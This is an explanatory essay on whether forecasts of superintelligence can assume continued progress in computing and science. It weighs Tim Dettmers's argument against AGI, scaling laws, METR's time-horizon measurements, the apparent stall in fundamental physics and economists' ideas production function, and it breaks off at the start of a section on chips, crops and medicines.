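# Can forecasts of superintelligence assume that science and computing keep progressing?

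## The argument, and the background needed to follow it

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. No such system exists. Forecasts of its arrival usually start from trends in computing. The computing power behind AI has grown exponentially for years, meaning that it has multiplied by a similar factor in each equal stretch of time. Many forecasters assume that this growth will continue, and some also assume that science will keep advancing. Critics object that fundamental physics, the search for the basic constituents and laws of nature, has slowed, that computer chips are near the end of their exponential improvement, and that AI will slow for similar reasons.

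Some forecast dates are now very close. In *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up. The magazine added that most people in the same circle still think the extreme risks are a few years away.

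Doubts that science and computing will keep progressing predate today's AI. West Texas A&M University (2013) acknowledged on a science Q&A page that Moore's law had held for forty years, with the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubling about every two years. But it argued that nothing guaranteed further doublings and that science sets outer limits on technology. A later online essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, lists five constraints on AI: computing power, algorithms, data, the growing difficulty of science, and the unpredictability of the world. It argues that any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. That is true, but it settles little, because growth that levels off follows an S-shaped curve, which can flatten near human ability or far above it.

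### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) combines physics and chips in one argument. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, and he has worked on running large models with fewer bits per number. He thinks AI is useful, and a month after the essay he published a guide urging people to automate their own work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

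Dettmers argues against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a capable human can do. He says "everything" has to include physical work, and complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave it out. The definition matters because part of his case is about robots, which he expects to stay limited since data from the physical world cost too much to collect. That part doesn't apply to a forecast about AI that does research at a keyboard, but his case against superintelligence does.

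He starts from the premise that computation is physical, so a chip has to bring data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data, he says, grow with the square of the distance. Memory therefore takes up almost all the area of a modern chip, and extra arithmetic units would sit idle for lack of data. He thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

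He then generalizes to the rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each further improvement of the same size to a system requires multiplying the resources. He gives two reasons. Resources take up space and time, so people can pool them only at a slowing rate. Ideas within a field also overlap, so a new one mostly refines an old one and adds little.

Physics is Dettmers's most striking example. An unnamed theorist at a leading university told him that theoretical work now consists of small refinements or made-up problems. Dettmers writes that higher energies at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have produced inconclusive results and ruled out more theories, and that experiments costing billions of dollars have left dark matter and dark energy unexplained. This is thin support for a rule about every field, because it consists of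 one conversation, one discipline and a mention of studies that he does not identify.

Much of the world's AI computing runs on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Dettmers says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, which anyone can check against price data. He attributes later gains to features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. For years, he says, better GPUs offset the exponential growth in the computing that AI models needed, so developers got steady gains at roughly steady cost. Now, he says, costs are growing exponentially, and he expects scaling to last one or two more years before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

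He thinks an AI that improves itself would still need resources and be subject to the same rule. He expects such a system to fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier of AI capabilities.

The argument has five steps:

1. In research fields generally, each further step of equal size multiplies the resources needed.
2. Physics shows this happening.
3. AI follows the same rule, and better chips no longer cancel the rising cost.
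4. Forecasts of superintelligence come true only if chips go on cancelling it.
5. So the forecasts fail.

Steps 1 and 2 and the claim about chips in step 3 are empirical. Historians and economists can count researchers, dollars and discoveries, and engineers can measure chips. Extending the rule from physics to AI is an inference by analogy and needs evidence from AI itself. Step 4 is a claim about other people's models. A reader can check it by taking a forecast, lowering its assumed rate of chip progress and seeing how the predicted date changes.

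The four steps alone don't establish the conclusion. Rising costs don't stop developers who can still pay, which is why Dettmers needs his one-or-two-year limit. And if AI needs only a few more expensive advances to reach the goal, developers may get there before the money runs out. Dettmers also weakens step 4 himself when he writes that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached frontier performance with few resources, and that innovations in research and software may come to matter more than scale. If they do, AI can keep progressing after GPUs stop improving.

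### Compute, scaling laws and better methods

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for 100 days at a fifth of their capacity, perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The fifth is realistic. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply to the hardware pessimists by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Fu estimates that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. He adds that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers trained them on older clusters than those now coming into use. He and Dettmers later debated the matter in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The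 MAD Podcast. Dettmers stressed the movement of data, while Fu stressed the performance that engineers still leave unused.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. In its simplest form, the law is E = a/Cᵇ, where E is the error, C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11% again. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Equal steps of improvement therefore need equal multiples of compute, which is Dettmers's rule in mathematical form.

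The same pattern appears outside language models. According to a summary of David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and the prediction of weather and oil reserves. Transistor counts rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

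Whether a developer can afford the next step depends on two other rates. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose that a developer takes one step a year, that each step needs k times the compute of the last, that price-performance grows g-fold a year and that methods become h times more efficient. The yearly bill then changes by this factor:

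k / (g × h)

With k = 2, g = 2 and no algorithmic progress (h = 1), the bill stays flat. Dettmers says these conditions no longer hold. If chips stop improving (g = 1), the bill doubles every year, unless methods become twice as efficient each year (h = 2), which keeps it flat. Forecasters use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Using the spare capacity Fu describes would provide a one-time gain. Going from 20% to full use, which no engineer expects to reach, would multiply the compute available from existing chips by five, enough for a little over two steps at k = 2.

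A good deal therefore depends on h. Dettmers expects little from it because he thinks the transformer is nearly optimal. A reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argued the opposite in the comments. The reader said that a scaling law describes one algorithm and doesn't limit better ones, and that humans prove better ones exist because they learn from far less data than language models do. The essay's author replied that evolution may have done part of the brain's training in advance, but also called the essay's point about algorithms its weakest.

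METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

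### Four meanings of "progress will not continue"

People who say that progress will not continue may mean that it will stop, slow down, cost more and more, or continue but no longer exponentially. Critics and forecasters often treat these claims as the same. An imaginary computing centre shows how they differ. Its machine has a speed of 100 today, and until now that speed has doubled every year on a budget of $1 billion a year.

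| What happens next | Speed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Budget in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend holds | 200 | 800 | 102,400 | $1 billion |
| Progress stops | 100 | 100 | 100 | $1 billion |
| Progress slows: doubling takes two years | 141 | 283 | 3,200 | $1 billion |
| Progress goes on, but the budget doubles yearly | 200 | 800 | 102,400 | $1,024 billion |
| Progress is no longer exponential: 100 more each year | 200 | 400 | 1,100 | $1 billion |

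Slower doubling is still exponential growth. After three years, the machine that doubles more slowly trails the one that gains 100 a year, but it overtakes in the sixth year and is almost three times as fast by the tenth. A few years of data can therefore mislead an observer about whether a technology is growing exponentially or linearly. Slower doubling moves a forecast date back, whereas a rising cost affects the date only once somebody refuses to pay.

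Dettmers makes several of these claims at different points. His rule about linear progress concerns the growing resources that progress requires. He comes close to saying that GPUs have stopped improving, and he predicts incremental rather than exponential gains for AI. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, showing that every discovery in physics takes more resources than the last does not show that discoveries will end.

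### Time horizon, and AI at the end of 2026

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on what one measures. Many forecasters use the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI on the same set, and fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half; forecasters also use an 80% version. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

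The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November 2026. These data fit Dettmers's rule that linear progress takes exponential resources if progress is measured by the logarithm of the horizon, which has risen linearly. If progress is measured by the horizon itself, exponential resources have produced exponential progress, which seems to contradict the rule.

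Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, argues that claims that AI is improving exponentially and claims that it is hitting a wall both need a scale with equal units, like a thermometer's, and that no scale of AI capability has them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports this for the time horizon. The paper re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

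The measure also has narrower limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. METR (2026) estimated horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. METR has also declined to fit an S-curve to the trend, because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in data from the early part of such a curve produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

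At the end of 2026, the strongest systems do hours of skilled technical work on their own, but unreliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

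People disagree about how well the benchmark trend reflects AI's ability to do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI can handle real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google, both at 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the length of real tasks AI can handle doubled every four months, it would make up a 33-fold shortfall in about 20 months. Naam replies that it is growing much more slowly, and that by his reading of OpenAI's figures, the gap widened from June to October.

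## Has fundamental physics stalled?

Dettmers backed his claim about physics with a single conversation. The public record is better evidence, and whether it shows a stall depends on what one counts. Physicists have confirmed no new fundamental theory in about fifty years, but they have made several major discoveries in that time, most recently in 2015. The cost of further research has risen steeply over the same period.

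### Discoveries since the 1970s

By the mid-1970s physicists had completed the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every known force except gravity, which Einstein's general relativity has covered since 1915. Skuse (2023), in *Fundamental Physics at the Crossroads*, calls the Standard Model a "cheat sheet" that particle physicists worked from for decades. In 2012 they found the last particle on it, the Higgs boson.

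| Discovery | Year | When theorists proposed it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z particles | 1983 | 1960s | Confirmed the Standard Model |
| Top quark | 1995 | 1973 | Confirmed the Standard Model |
| Neutrino masses | 1998 | 1957–1962 | The Standard Model needs an addition, and nobody knows which |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 | 1917, as an optional term in Einstein's equations | Revived the term; its cause is unknown |
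| Higgs boson | 2012 | 1964 | Completed the Standard Model's list of particles |
| Gravitational waves | 2015 | 1916 | Confirmed general relativity and gave astronomers a new way to observe |

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist and probably the best-known critic of her own field, writes in Cosmos' *Who's killing physics?* that experiments have confirmed theories that were already half a century old and ruled out the ideas that came later.

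She is right about the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. Neutrino masses fit her pattern less well. Physicists had speculated about them since 1957, but the Standard Model gave neutrinos no mass, so the 1998 measurements at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan exposed a gap in it.

Hardly anyone expected to find that the universe's expansion was accelerating. When the cosmologist Joshua Frieman was planning a 1997 workshop on whether the universe needed some "missing energy", only a few dozen people signed up at first. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts that many more people wanted to come after two teams announced, in early 1998, that an unidentified repulsion was driving exploding stars away. Einstein's equations allowed for such an effect but did not predict it.

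The best candidate for a confirmed theory from after the 1970s is inflation, the idea that the universe ballooned in its first instant. Theorists worked out in the early 1980s that inflation would leave ripples of nearly, but not exactly, equal strength at all sizes, and satellites later measured such ripples. Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a pattern in the oldest light in the universe. Skuse reports that decades of searching have not found this pattern, and that theorists have devised versions of inflation in which it never appears. Failing to find the pattern therefore can't rule out inflation, so most physicists don't consider it established in the way the Standard Model is.

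### What the searches have ruled out

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends protons both ways round a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. Physicists count each kind of collision and compare the counts with the Standard Model's predictions. A new particle would show up as a surplus, such as too many pairs of electrons at one combined energy, or too many collisions in which momentum seems to vanish because an undetected particle carried it away.

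Before the LHC started, many theorists expected it to find supersymmetric particles, which are heavier partners of the known ones. Supersymmetry would have explained why the Higgs boson is so light, but only if some of the partners were not much heavier than the Higgs. The LHC's collision energy rose from 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in 2010 to 13.6 TeV in 2022. Its experimenters found the Higgs, with a mass equivalent to 0.125 TeV, but no particle outside the Standard Model.

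In the simplest scenarios, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have ruled out gluinos, the supersymmetric partners of the particles that bind quarks together, below about 2.3 TeV. They have also ruled out close relatives of the Z particle below about 5 TeV. Each limit assumes that the new particle decays in a particular way, so a lighter particle that decays differently could still be in the data undetected. Even so, the results cast serious doubt on the versions of supersymmetry that most theorists had hoped for.

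Dark matter accounts for about 85% of the matter in the universe, and physicists know of it only through its gravity. Their favourite candidate has long been the WIMP, a weakly interacting massive particle. They look for WIMPs by filling a tank deep underground with very pure liquid xenon or argon and waiting for one to hit a nucleus, which would give off a flash of light. When they find none, they publish an upper limit on the "cross section", the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a WIMP. A smaller limit means they have ruled out rarer collisions.

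*Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026) reports a limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres for a WIMP a little over a hundred times as heavy as a proton, based on 791 days of data from 3.3 tonnes of argon in Canada. Xenon detectors have set much tighter limits. XENONnT, in Italy, has reached 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ for lighter WIMPs, according to the review *Hunting dark matter* (2026). LUX-ZEPLIN, a ten-tonne xenon detector in a former gold mine in South Dakota, reached about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ in 2024.

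In September 2026 the LZ team announced one collision that it could not explain. A xenon nucleus had recoiled with an energy of about 248,000 electronvolts, far more than the simplest kinds of WIMP would usually give it. The Brighter Side of News' *LUX-ZEPLIN detector makes surprising discovery in search for dark matter* describes months of checks for radioactive decay, stray neutrons and detector faults. A radioactive calibration source was removed 25 minutes before the event, but it had been on the opposite side of the detector.

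Physicists express the strength of such evidence in standard deviations, or sigma, and claim a discovery only at five sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. The LZ event is at 2.6 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 200 tries. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter," the team's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said in SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026). Physicists run so many searches that they should expect an occasional one-in-200 result by chance.

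For twenty years, the muon anomaly was the most famous sign of new physics. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends on a number, g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone in empty space. But short-lived particles constantly appear and disappear around it and shift g slightly. Undiscovered particles would also shift g, so physicists calculate the anomaly a = (g − 2)/2 from the Standard Model and check whether the measured value matches.

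*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) explains why the experiment used muons. In most theories, a new particle of mass M shifts the magnetic anomaly, a, of a particle of mass m in proportion to m²/M², so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to it as the electron. The team stored muons in a magnetic ring at Fermilab, near Chicago, and measured how fast their spin turned relative to their direction of travel. That rate is a × (q/m) × B, where q is the muon's charge and B is the magnetic field, so the rate and the field together give a.

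An earlier experiment at Brookhaven, in New York, had found a gap between measurement and theory that grew to about 3.5 sigma as the calculations improved. The Fermilab team set out to measure a four times as precisely, and beat its target. It announced its final value in June 2025, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. In units of 10⁻¹¹, these are the figures:

- The world average of the measurements is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5.
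- The theorists' consensus prediction of 2020 was 116,591,810 ± 43.
- Their revised prediction of 2025 is 116,592,033 ± 62.

The measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by almost six sigma, enough to claim a discovery, but from the 2025 prediction by 0.6 sigma, which is ordinary agreement. The measured value hardly changed in that time.

The anomaly is gone for now because the calculation changed. The hardest part of the calculation is the effect of quarks, which theorists used to work out from data on collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. Newer collision data contradicted the older data, so theorists relied on supercomputer simulations for the 2025 prediction. Nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree, and a later revision could reopen a gap between prediction and measurement.

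### Dark energy may be changing

The strongest current hint of new physics comes from maps of galaxies. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the standard theory, it is an energy of empty space whose density stays constant as space expands. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a set of 5,000 optical fibres on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Astronomers measure how large that distance appears at different epochs to work out how fast the universe was expanding.

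They describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its density, w. A constant dark energy has w = −1 at all times. To test for change, cosmologists fit a formula with two adjustable numbers:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

The variable a is the size of the universe relative to today, so a = 1 now and a = 0.5 when distances were half as large. If dark energy is constant, w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0. DESI's 2025 data, combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe), gave a w₀ of about −0.42. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that the same fit put wₐ at −1.75, with an uncertainty of 0.58. The formula then gives a w of about −1.3 at a = 0.5. As space expands, dark energy grows denser when w is below −1 and thins out when w is above −1, so in this fit it first grew denser and is now thinning out.

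The statistical evidence for changing dark energy has been uneven. In DESI's first results, in April 2024, it ranged from 2.5 to 3.9 sigma when researchers combined them with the microwave background and one of three supernova collections. The 2025 results, based on more than twice as many galaxies, gave 3.1 sigma without supernovas and between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma with them. The highest figure came from using supernovas from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project.

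Astronomers then rechecked the supernova data. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes a recalibration that cut the figure for the Dark Energy Survey's sample from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, and a similar reanalysis that cut another sample's figure from 3.8 to 3.4. *Model-independent Constraints on Dark Energy Density* (2026) found figures of around 3 sigma for all three updated collections, within 0.2 sigma of one another. Two of those figures fell to about 2.5 or 2.6 when the supernovas' brightness was averaged differently.

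*DESI DR2 Results IV*, the DESI team's July 2026 update, added a new measurement from hydrogen gas between the galaxies. It put the hint at 2.7 sigma when combined with the microwave background alone, and at 3 to 3.5 sigma with supernovas added. The supernova collections now agree with each other, which makes the hint more credible than when the result depended on which collection was used. But the hint has not grown stronger since 2025, and a real effect should grow stronger as data accumulate.

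Cosmologists disagree about the evidence that dark energy is changing. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) argues instead that the preference for changing dark energy falls below two sigma if free electrons scattered more of the microwave background than cosmologists usually assume. The paper gets this result by setting aside the measurements that normally determine how much scattering took place.

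The Dark Energy Survey's six-year analysis, published in January 2026, covered 669 million galaxies and found that models with constant and changing dark energy fit the data about equally well, according to Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*. Neither model explained how matter clumps together. DESI has finished its five-year map, which contains 47 million galaxies and quasars, compared with the 14 million galaxies behind the 2025 result. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) says the team expects to publish the first papers on the full data by 2027. If the evidence for changing dark energy reaches five sigma in those papers, it will be the biggest surprise in cosmology since 1998, though physicists would still need a theory to explain it.

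### The Livingston plot and the price of the next machine

Particle physicists once had their own version of Moore's law. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron with Ernest Lawrence, plotted the energy of the leading accelerators against the year they opened. The plot showed that the energy was growing roughly exponentially.

No single design kept to that line for long, but for half a century another was ready to take over when one levelled off. Early machines pushed particles with a single high voltage, which was limited by sparking. Cyclotrons sent them in circles through a magnetic field, but the particles fell out of step with the alternating voltage as they approached the speed of light. Engineers replaced cyclotrons with synchrotrons, which strengthen the field as the particles speed up, and then learned to squeeze the beam so that the magnets could be smaller. Later they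 fired two beams at each other instead of one at a fixed target, and built superconducting magnets to bend higher-energy beams.

Physicists compare colliders with older machines by calculating the beam energy that would produce an equivalent collision with a fixed target. On that measure, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's machine reached roughly 7 × 10⁵ electronvolts in 1932, and Fermilab's Tevatron reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ in 1987, a tenfold rise about every six years. The LHC's 2022 collisions correspond to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, so since 1987 a tenfold rise has taken about twenty years.

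Accelerator energies fell off their exponential trend because Congress stopped funding the next machine, not because engineers had run out of ideas. The United States had started digging an 87-kilometre ring in Texas for the Superconducting Super Collider, with planned collisions of 40 TeV. Had it opened around 2000, it would have kept energies on the old trend. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, when the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion.

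With magnets of a given strength, a collider's ring has to grow in proportion to the energy of the particles it accelerates. CERN, which runs the LHC, saved money by building it in a tunnel dug for an earlier machine. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would need a new tunnel, 91 kilometres around.

| Proposed machine | What it would do | Estimated cost | Earliest start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
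| High-Luminosity LHC (CERN) | Same energy as the LHC, many more collisions | About 1 billion Swiss francs | 2030 | Under construction |
| FCC, electron stage (CERN) | Study the Higgs boson precisely, at up to 0.365 TeV | About 15 billion Swiss francs | Late 2040s | CERN's strategy group recommended it in December 2025; member states plan to decide around 2028 |
| FCC, proton stage (CERN) | Collisions at about 85 TeV in the same tunnel | About 19 billion francs more | 2070s | Depends on the electron stage |
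| Circular Electron Positron Collider (China) | Similar to the FCC's electron stage | About 36 billion yuan ($5 billion) | None set | Missing from the national plan for 2026–2030; its backers intend to reapply |
| Muon collider (United States) | Collisions at about 10 TeV in a smaller ring | No firm estimate | None set | Early research; a National Academies panel backed it in June 2025 |

Japan has also discussed hosting an International Linear Collider for more than a decade without committing to it. In December 2025, private donors pledged about $1 billion towards the FCC, a large donation for physics but only about a twentieth of the price. The FCC's electron stage is meant for precision and wouldn't set an energy record. On CERN's schedule, the next rise in collision energy would come in the 2070s. Energy on Livingston's measure would then have grown tenfold about every thirty years,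 on average, since the LHC.

Dark-matter detectors have grown as well. LZ's predecessor, LUX, ran from 2013 to 2016 with about 300 kilograms of xenon. LZ uses ten tonnes, and *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) describes plans for a successor with up to 100 tonnes. Here the extra xenon greatly improved sensitivity. LZ has 33 times as much as LUX had and can rule out collisions about 50 times rarer. Progress has been exponential if measured by sensitivity, but these detectors have found no dark-matter particles.

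### Who or what is to blame

In *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics* (Nautilus), Hossenfelder argues that physicists have plenty of data and blames theorists' methods, which she says have produced "loads of wrong predictions". She estimates that theorists made tens of thousands of predictions of what the LHC would find beyond the Standard Model, and all failed. In her view, theorists invent particles and symmetries to fix theories that are merely ugly, then approve one another's papers and grants. She wants them to work on mathematically well-defined problems instead, as the physicists behind the great breakthroughs did.

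She also roughly estimates how much effort now goes into physics. The number of physicists grew about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2000. If that growth was exponential, today's physicists put in as many hours in 14 months as their predecessors did in the 40 years from about 1920. She admits that she isn't serious about the estimate, since work on a hard idea can't simply be divided among more people. Still, the growth in numbers weakens the common defence that science has always had slow patches, because earlier ones involved far fewer people.

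The response to the LZ event partly supports her view. The reference list of *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) includes at least thirteen papers from September 2026 alone about this one collision. Their explanations range from dark matter sped up by cosmic rays to neutrons that disappear. At most one of them can be right, and quite possibly none is. But physicists have to propose explanations before anyone can test them. In late November, the Russian-language article *Тяжёлое «хиггсино» может объяснить необычный сигнал тёмной материи* (2026) described a proposal whose proponents had already checked it against data from a neutrino observatory at the South Pole.

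Peter Shor, a mathematician known for his work on quantum computing, made a similar reply to Hossenfelder. He pointed out that physicists also put forward baseless speculations between 1900 and 1975, and that some of these, such as Max Planck's idea that light comes in chunks, won Nobel Prizes. He thinks the difference now is that experiments no longer separate the good guesses from the bad. If so, better habits would reduce bad papers but wouldn't by themselves produce discoveries.

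Shor was commenting on a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. Woit and the physicist Lee Smolin had each published a book in 2006 attacking the dominance of string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and tries to unite gravity with the other forces. Smolin argued that universities hired and funded string theorists at the expense of young people with other ideas. In *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years*, Woit attributes the lack of progress more to the success of the Standard Model, which works so well at every energy tested that theorists have no errors to learn from. He complains that they responded by clinging to failed programmes. He looked through the courses at five leading American departments and found that MIT was still training graduate students in supersymmetry years after experiments at the LHC had failed to find it.

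The string theorist Warren Siegel replied that people would move on if there were anything else to move on to. Loop quantum gravity, which Smolin favours, has also had decades of work without a confirmed prediction, though far fewer people have worked on it. Theorists do respond to evidence, if slowly. Woit himself quotes John Ellis, a lifelong champion of supersymmetry, as saying that he would now be reluctant to give a doctoral student a thesis on it alone, because employers want something else. Smolin and Woit make a fair case that the field wasted talent, but it is much harder to show that those physicists would have found anything if they had worked on other ideas.

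Other physicists think that what remains to be discovered is out of experiments' reach. "The problem is driven by physics, not by sociology," Alessandro Strumia wrote under Woit's post. He argued that colliders still run on electrons and electromagnetism because the heavier particles physicists have discovered have almost no practical use, even for building better colliders, so the machines get bigger, slower and more expensive. The energies at which most theorists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to merge are nearly a million billion times the LHC's. A ring that reached those energies with the LHC's magnets would be more than 2,000 light-years around.

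Woit accepts most of this. Hossenfelder does not, because new particles at high energy would also slightly change what happens at low energy, and physicists can look for those changes with precise measurements. She also thinks that physicists have neglected quantum effects in systems of many particles. The muon experiment was such a precision test, and its result ended up agreeing with the Standard Model. But the two remaining hints, from DESI and LZ, both come from projects that don't use a collider, which supports her point that higher energy isn't the only way forward.

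Some physicists deny that there is a stall. String theorists point to Juan Maldacena's 1997 discovery that certain theories of gravity are mathematically equivalent to theories without gravity, which has taught them a lot about black holes. The equivalence holds in universes with a different curvature from ours, so it is progress in mathematics but not yet a confirmed theory of nature. Skuse makes the more modest claim that physics is nowhere near the practical limits of experiment in the areas he covers, and that each null result narrows the search.

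Physics has kept progressing outside its foundations. In condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, theorists predicted in 2005 and 2006 that some materials would insulate inside but conduct along their edges, and experimenters made one in 2007. By comparison, physicists took 48 years to find the Higgs boson after predicting it. Astronomers first detected gravitational waves in 2015 and now have more than 200 candidate detections. *The Year in Physics* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes a black hole of 50 million solar masses that the James Webb Space Telescope found in the early universe. It has no visible galaxy around it, although astronomers had thought that galaxies formed first.

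Hossenfelder agrees that these fields are comparatively healthy. But she argues that they depend on computing power and miniaturization, which came from discoveries made a century ago, and that they too will stagnate unless physicists find new foundations. She doesn't say when, and physicists still have much to work out from the existing foundations. For example, they discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and still can't fully explain them, though hardly anyone doubts that ordinary quantum mechanics is enough to do it.

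## Whether research gets harder in every field, and what physics shows about AI

Dettmers argues that in all research, including physics, each further step of the same size multiplies the resources needed. Economists have tested something close to this rule with data from several industries, and they mostly find that research does get harder. But they also have a formula that shows how a technology can keep improving exponentially while research on it gets harder.

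### The ideas production function

Economists call the formula the ideas production function. It relates the speed at which a technology improves to the research effort and to the level that the technology has already reached. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a version equivalent to this one:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × S^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. S is research effort, roughly the number of scientists. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many scientists make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1 they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

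growth rate of A = S^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of scientists can keep a technology growing by the same percentage forever. If β is positive, A^β keeps rising, so the same scientists achieve a smaller percentage gain each year.

Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction rise at the same rate. S^λ grows λ times as fast as S, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Setting the two equal gives λ × (growth of S) = β × (growth of A), or:

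growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5 and effort grows by 5% a year. The technology then grows by 10% a year. After 14 years, effort has doubled and the technology has improved fourfold, so A^0.5 has also doubled. Each scientist now contributes half as much percentage growth as before, but there are twice as many scientists, so the technology still grows by 10% a year.

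If effort had stayed fixed from the start, the technology would have improved fourfold in 20 years instead of about sevenfold, and its growth would have fallen to 5% a year. Growth would keep falling but never reach zero. That is partly an assumption, because the formula has no term for a field where nothing is left to find, or where the next discovery requires an experiment nobody can afford. Fundamental physics may be such a field.

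If people do the research, research effort can't grow faster than the population forever. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a larger share of people doing research, and none of these trends can continue indefinitely. He therefore thinks growth could slow markedly. He also names forces that could prevent this, such as AI that does research itself, or more research by talented people who never had the chance to do it, including people in China and India and women everywhere.

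### Chips, crops and medicines

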